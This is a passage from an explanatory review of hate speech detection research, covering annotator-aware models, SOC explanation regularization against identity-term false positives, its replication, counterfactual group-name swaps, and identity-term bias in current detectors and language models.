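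The ordinary and multi-task models classified 1,945 posts differently. In 58% of these cases, the ordinary model wrongly flagged a harmless post, often one containing a slur or the name of a group, and the multi-task model did not. One example is "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", which a quarter of its annotators had labelled as hate. In another 22%, the multi-task model missed a hateful post that the ordinary one caught. Overall, the multi-task model made about 890 fewer false positives but missed about 290 more hateful posts. This trade-off might be acceptable to a website that mainly wants to avoid deleting harmless posts but unacceptable to one that needs to catch threats.

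The amount of disagreement among the 18 separate predictions also gives a measure of the model's uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, this uncertainty averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. It was highest for false positives, at 0.199, so a website could send posts with divided predictions to a human moderator. Training took 22.3 minutes, slightly longer than the 20.5 for the ordinary classifier but much less than the 158.4 for the ensemble.

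The advantage was less clear on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotions by 82 annotators. The multi-task model did better than the ordinary one on two of six emotions and worse on four. After the researchers removed annotators who had labelled few comments, the multi-task model did better on four, but the two models' score ranges still largely overlapped.

### Later models of annotators

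Sarumi and colleagues found that a simpler design works better for predicting individual labels. They add a marker identifying the annotator to the end of each post, and the model learns what each marker implies. On the Gab corpus, this design scored an F1 of 76.5, against 70.5 for their version of the multi-task model.

Belay and colleagues tested another approach on the corpus in 2026. They sorted the annotators into three clusters by how often each pair agreed, then trained a model to predict each cluster's label, so it didn't have to learn an individual's habits from very few examples. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts. Their multi-task model scored 73.6 with clusters, compared with 71.9 for a version with individual annotators, which they took from earlier work. The scores varied by nearly three points between runs, so this difference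 may not be meaningful.

Belay and colleagues' majority-vote model scored only 47.4, which makes their clustered model's improvement over it look much larger than it probably is. A program that labelled every post in the corpus "not hate" would score about 47.5. The majority-vote model in *Dealing with Disagreements* would score roughly 76 on the same measure, judging by its precision and recall. The two papers used different models and test sets, but the comparison suggests that the baseline had learned almost nothing about hate speech, and that a well-trained majority-vote model might match the clustered one.

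## Reducing false positives caused by identity terms

Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on the Gab Hate Corpus, and it flagged both a hateful Gab post and a harmless New York Times sentence containing "black" as hate speech. In their ACL paper, they changed how the model learns from words such as "black" and compared this with deleting those words.

### Choosing the terms, and the cost of deleting them

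The researchers took the terms from their logistic regression model, whose word weights can be read directly. They ranked the words by weight and picked 25 near the top that identify a group. The list includes "muslim", "jews", "gay", "women", "white" and "mexican", along with "race", "religion", "allah" and "democat", apparently a misspelling of "democrat". It reflects which words mattered in the Gab data and is not a general inventory of groups. Immigrants, liberals and communists are among the corpus's most frequent targets, but those words are not on the list.

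The obvious remedy is word removal, which deletes the terms from both the training and the test text. Kennedy and colleagues tried this on logistic regression with random subsets of the list. The more terms they deleted, the fewer Times articles the model wrongly flagged, but the worse it became at detecting hate on Gab. With all 25 terms deleted, its accuracy on the Times articles rose from 75.61% to 89.72%, while its F1 on Gab fell from 59.60% to 53.37%. The model misses real hate speech because the corpus defines hate as an attack on a group, and deletion hides the group, as when "Muslims are a disease" becomes "are a disease".

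### How SOC measures a word's influence

The researchers had to measure a word's influence before they could reduce it without deleting the word. BERT has no single weight per word, so they used Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), a post-hoc explanation method from *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019).

A simpler method, input occlusion, masks a word and records how much the model's score changes, but that change depends on the surrounding words. If a film review contains the phrase "not interesting", masking "interesting" makes the review's score less negative, so occlusion scores "interesting" as negative, even though the negativity comes from combining it with "not".

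SOC deals with this by varying the neighbours:

1. Choose a word or phrase, p, in a post.
2. Keep p, but replace the words around it with others sampled from a language model.
3. Compute the classifier's score, s, which is its raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "non-hate".
4. Mask p with padding tokens, which carry no meaning, and compute the score again.
5. Subtract the second score from the first, repeat with other sampled neighbours, and average the differences.

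In symbols, with the average taken over the sampled neighbours:

φ(p) = average of [s(text with p) − s(text with p masked)]

For example, SOC can score "very" in "The film is very interesting" by repeatedly replacing "is" and "interesting" with other words and averaging the effect of masking "very" each time. In a hate speech classifier, a positive score φ means the word pushes the prediction towards "hate" across many contexts.

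Jin and colleagues tested the method on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The method's scores for phrases correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.41 for input occlusion.

When Kennedy and colleagues applied SOC to their Gab classifier, the 20 words with the highest average scores included slurs but also "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican" and "mosques". "Nitrous" was also among them, probably because BERT splits uncommon words into pieces and "nitrous" starts with the same letters as a racial slur.

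### The training penalty

Explanation regularization adds these scores to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L' + α Σ φ(w)²

Here L' is the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the model's prediction is far from the label. The sum covers every listed identity term, w, that appears in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the scores are squared, a term is penalised for pushing the prediction in either direction, and one large score adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total.

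Suppose that in an invented hateful post, "Muslims have poisoned this town", the word "Muslims" has a score of 1.5 and the classification loss is 0.30. Suppose also that one adjustment to the model would cut the score to 0.5 but raise the loss to 0.60, because the model would be less certain that the post is hateful.

| | Total loss before the adjustment | Total loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.30 + 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.525 | 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.625 |
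| α = 1.0 | 0.30 + 1.0 × 1.5² = 2.55 | 0.60 + 1.0 × 0.5² = 0.85 |

The adjustment increases the total at α = 0.1, so this post does not push training towards it, but at α = 1.0 it cuts the total by two-thirds. A stronger penalty therefore suppresses identity terms even where this makes some hateful posts harder to recognise.

The model can still use a group's name together with its context, because φ is an average over sampled neighbours. Suppose "Muslims" adds nothing to the score in four sampled contexts and adds one point in a fifth, hostile context. Its φ is 0.2, and at α = 1.0 the penalty is only 0.04. Input occlusion on the hostile sentence alone would give an importance score of 1 and a penalty of 1. SOC therefore mainly penalises a word's contribution across all contexts, with only a small penalty for an effect that depends on a nearby word such as "poisoned".

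This separation is only approximate. To save time during training, Kennedy and colleagues drew just five samples and varied only the words in a five-word window, so more distant words could still affect φ. Even so, one pass through the Gab data took almost 20 minutes instead of five.

### Results on Gab posts and Times articles

They trained and tested each version of BERT ten times on the Gab posts. To measure false positives, they also collected 12,500 New York Times articles (later papers from the same group call them sentences), sampled evenly across the 25 terms. They assumed that none was hateful, apart from any hate speech the newspaper quoted, so they counted every article a model flagged as a false positive.

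The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs. The last column converts mean accuracy into a number of articles.

| Method | F1 on Gab (%) | Times accuracy (%) | False positives per 12,500 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.91 ± 3.1 | 77.79 ± 4.8 | 2,776 |
| Word removal | 63.44 ± 3.1 | 89.78 ± 3.8 | 1,278 |
| Input occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.14 ± 3.2 | 89.43 ± 4.3 | 1,321 |
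| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.52 ± 1.3 | 83.16 ± 5.0 | 2,105 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 66.67 ± 2.5 | 90.06 ± 2.6 | 1,243 |

The stronger SOC penalty (α = 1.0) cut false positives on the Times articles by 55%. Its mean F1 was 1.2 points below plain BERT's and 2.9 points below that of the weaker penalty (α = 0.1). But F1 varied a lot between runs. The range within one standard deviation of the mean was about 65 to 71 for plain BERT and 64 to 69 for the stronger penalty, so it is unclear whether either penalty changed F1. The stronger penalty's gain in Times accuracy is much clearer, because its accuracy range does not overlap plain BERT's, although the weaker penalty's does.

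SOC's main advantage over word removal is recall. At α = 1.0 the two methods had almost the same Times accuracy, but SOC's recall was 69.41% and word removal's was 60.08%. SOC caught about 258 of the 372 hateful posts in the test set, and word removal caught about 223. Sampling the neighbours also seems to have helped a little, because input occlusion reached a similar Times accuracy with a lower mean F1.

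The stronger penalty did not reduce false positives on Gab itself. Precision fell from 69.87% to 64.29%, which implies roughly 143 wrongly flagged posts in the test set, up from about 107. The model may have come to rely on other words instead. After regularization, "traitor", "blamed", "infection" and "poisoned" rose in the SOC ranking, and Kennedy and colleagues interpret this as the model learning from the context of identity terms. But two words with little connection to hate also rose, "stayed" by 5,606 places and "alive" by 1,013.

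The researchers repeated the experiment on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with ten of the terms and 5,000 Times articles. Plain BERT already had an accuracy of 92.29% on the Times articles, which left less room for improvement. SOC at α = 1.0 raised the accuracy to 95.40%, while F1 fell from 55.44% to 54.97%, a drop well within the variation between runs.

The stronger penalty had mixed results when models were trained on one site and tested on the other. It raised F1 from 53.80% to 56.82% for models trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, but lowered it from 42.84% to 39.20% for those trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront.

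### How well the claims hold up

A model's score on the Times articles does not measure whether it misses hate speech, because a program that never flagged anything would score 100%. In USC's account of the work, however, Dawson describes the rise from 77% to 90% as an improvement in telling hate from non-hate. Kennedy was more cautious, telling Dawson that the work "makes incremental progress".

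The F1 scores also depend on the test set, where 23% of posts were hateful. With a smaller share of hateful posts, a classifier has more harmless posts to flag by mistake, which lowers precision. In a 2020 follow-up, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri, Davani and colleagues divided the corpus so that about 9% of each part was hateful. Explanation regularization raised Times accuracy from 72.08% to 81.22%, but F1 fell from 49.60% to 43.37%. These results are only loosely comparable with those in the ACL paper, because the follow-up used RoBERTa and a simpler penalty that masks each term without sampling its neighbours.

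Jin and colleagues also tried setting the identity terms' initial representations to zero, which is close to removing the words. This did about as well as regularization, with an F1 of 43.76% and a Times accuracy of 83.21%, but regularization was better at equalising false positive rates between groups on template sentences.

Another weakness is that the penalty relies on a fixed list and does nothing directly about terms missing from it. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested this on English tweets labelled for misogyny. On template sentences about women, the SOC penalty raised AUC from plain BERT's 71.0% to 78.1%. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, AUC fell to 68.6%. F1 on ordinary tweets was 70.2% for plain BERT, 60.5% with the full list and 43.7% with the shortened one, so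 on this dataset the penalty lowered F1 even when the list covered the right words.

Their own method doesn't need a list of identity terms. It trains BERT to spread its attention over more of the sentence when building each word's representation, which makes any one word less likely to determine the classification. It scored 80.1% on AUC and 70.8% on F1.

### The replication

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the ACL experiments, largely with the original code. They did not publish a result for α = 1.0 on Gab.

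| Dataset and method | F1, original (%) | F1, replication (%) | Times accuracy, original (%) | Times accuracy, replication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, BERT | 67.91 | 60.14 | 77.79 | 70.48 |
| Gab, word removal | 63.44 | 57.84 | 89.78 | 84.35 |
| Gab, SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.52 | 64.24 | 83.16 | 74.56 |
| Stormfront, BERT | 55.44 | 56.54 | 92.29 | 91.87 |
| Stormfront, SOC, α = 1.0 | 54.97 | 56.93 | 95.40 | 90.86 |

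These Gab scores were all lower than the originals, but SOC still beat plain BERT by about four points on both measures. On Stormfront, SOC's Times accuracy was one point lower than BERT's, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The safest conclusion is that the original three-point gain did not reappear.

Purohit and colleagues reached different conclusions. They said they could not reproduce the claim that SOC's main advantage over word removal on Gab is higher recall, because their scores were lower overall. But in their results, SOC's recall was 66.21% and word removal's was 55.98%, a bigger gap than in the original. They also said they had reproduced the improvements on Stormfront, although their Times accuracy went down there.

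The researchers report means over ten runs but also say that they lacked the time to run the SOC version several times, so it is unclear how many runs these averages include.

They also tested SOC on a set of tweets, where it raised F1 from 51.58% to 66.38% at α = 1.0. This was by far the largest gain on any dataset. They did not report Times accuracy for these models.

### Swapping one group's name for another

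Davani's next two papers on the problem took a different approach, based on swapping one group's name for another. If a harmless sentence about Muslims would remain harmless with "Jews" in place of "Muslims", a classifier should give both versions similar scores. Earlier researchers had applied this rule to every possible swap in non-hateful text, but a stereotype about one group may make no sense about another. For example, telling Mexicans to go back to their countries is an attack on immigrants, and the sentence loses that meaning if it is about women.

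In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) therefore filtered the swaps. They replaced each group's name with others from a list of 77 and used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable each new sentence was. They kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original, then penalised the classifier for scoring the two sentences differently.

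They tried this on an older type of neural network trained on Stormfront. When they swapped group names in neutral template sentences, the average gap between the versions' scores shrank from 0.43 to 0.04, but F1 fell from 53.38% to 49.60%. Masking the group names reduced the gap nearly as much, to 0.08, with an F1 of 50.63%.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) reported stronger results with BERT. On the Gab Hate Corpus, F1 stayed at 73.3% while the gap on neutral sentences fell from 1.99 to 0.87. On Stormfront, F1 rose from 78.52% to 81.99%. On the Times text, a measure of how much false positive rates differed between groups fell from 6.6 to 2.4. This result is hard to compare with the ACL paper's because it does not show how many sentences the model wrongly flagged overall.

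The team also changed how it interpreted one of its tests. In 2020 it expected a good model to keep a large gap between swapped versions of a stereotypical sentence, since the swap changes the meaning, but in 2021 it counted a smaller gap as fairer.

GPT-2's estimates are only a rough guide to whether a swap preserves meaning. When three annotators, all from the research team, chose the better of two swaps, they agreed with the model 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) found that the filter often let through ungrammatical or implausible Dutch sentences. For example, it accepted "young" in place of "female" in a sentence about "coming out as female".

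### Identity-term bias in current models

Dedicated hate speech detectors can still react strongly to identity terms. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes a test of several detectors on text written by language models. All but one performed poorly on text about gay people, mainly because of false positives. In this test, the toxicity scorer Perspective correctly flagged 87 of the texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. An earlier version of the benchmark had not shown this pattern, so the pattern may partly reflect the new sample of text.

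General-purpose language models seem to have much less of this problem. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four recent models from Chinese developers to classify short test sentences about seven groups. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. Among sentences that differed only in the group's name, the excess for black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, and most differences between groups largely disappeared.

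The models showed clearer bias in the hate speech they missed. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but treated the same sentence about women as dislike of one individual. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex, the gaps narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant.
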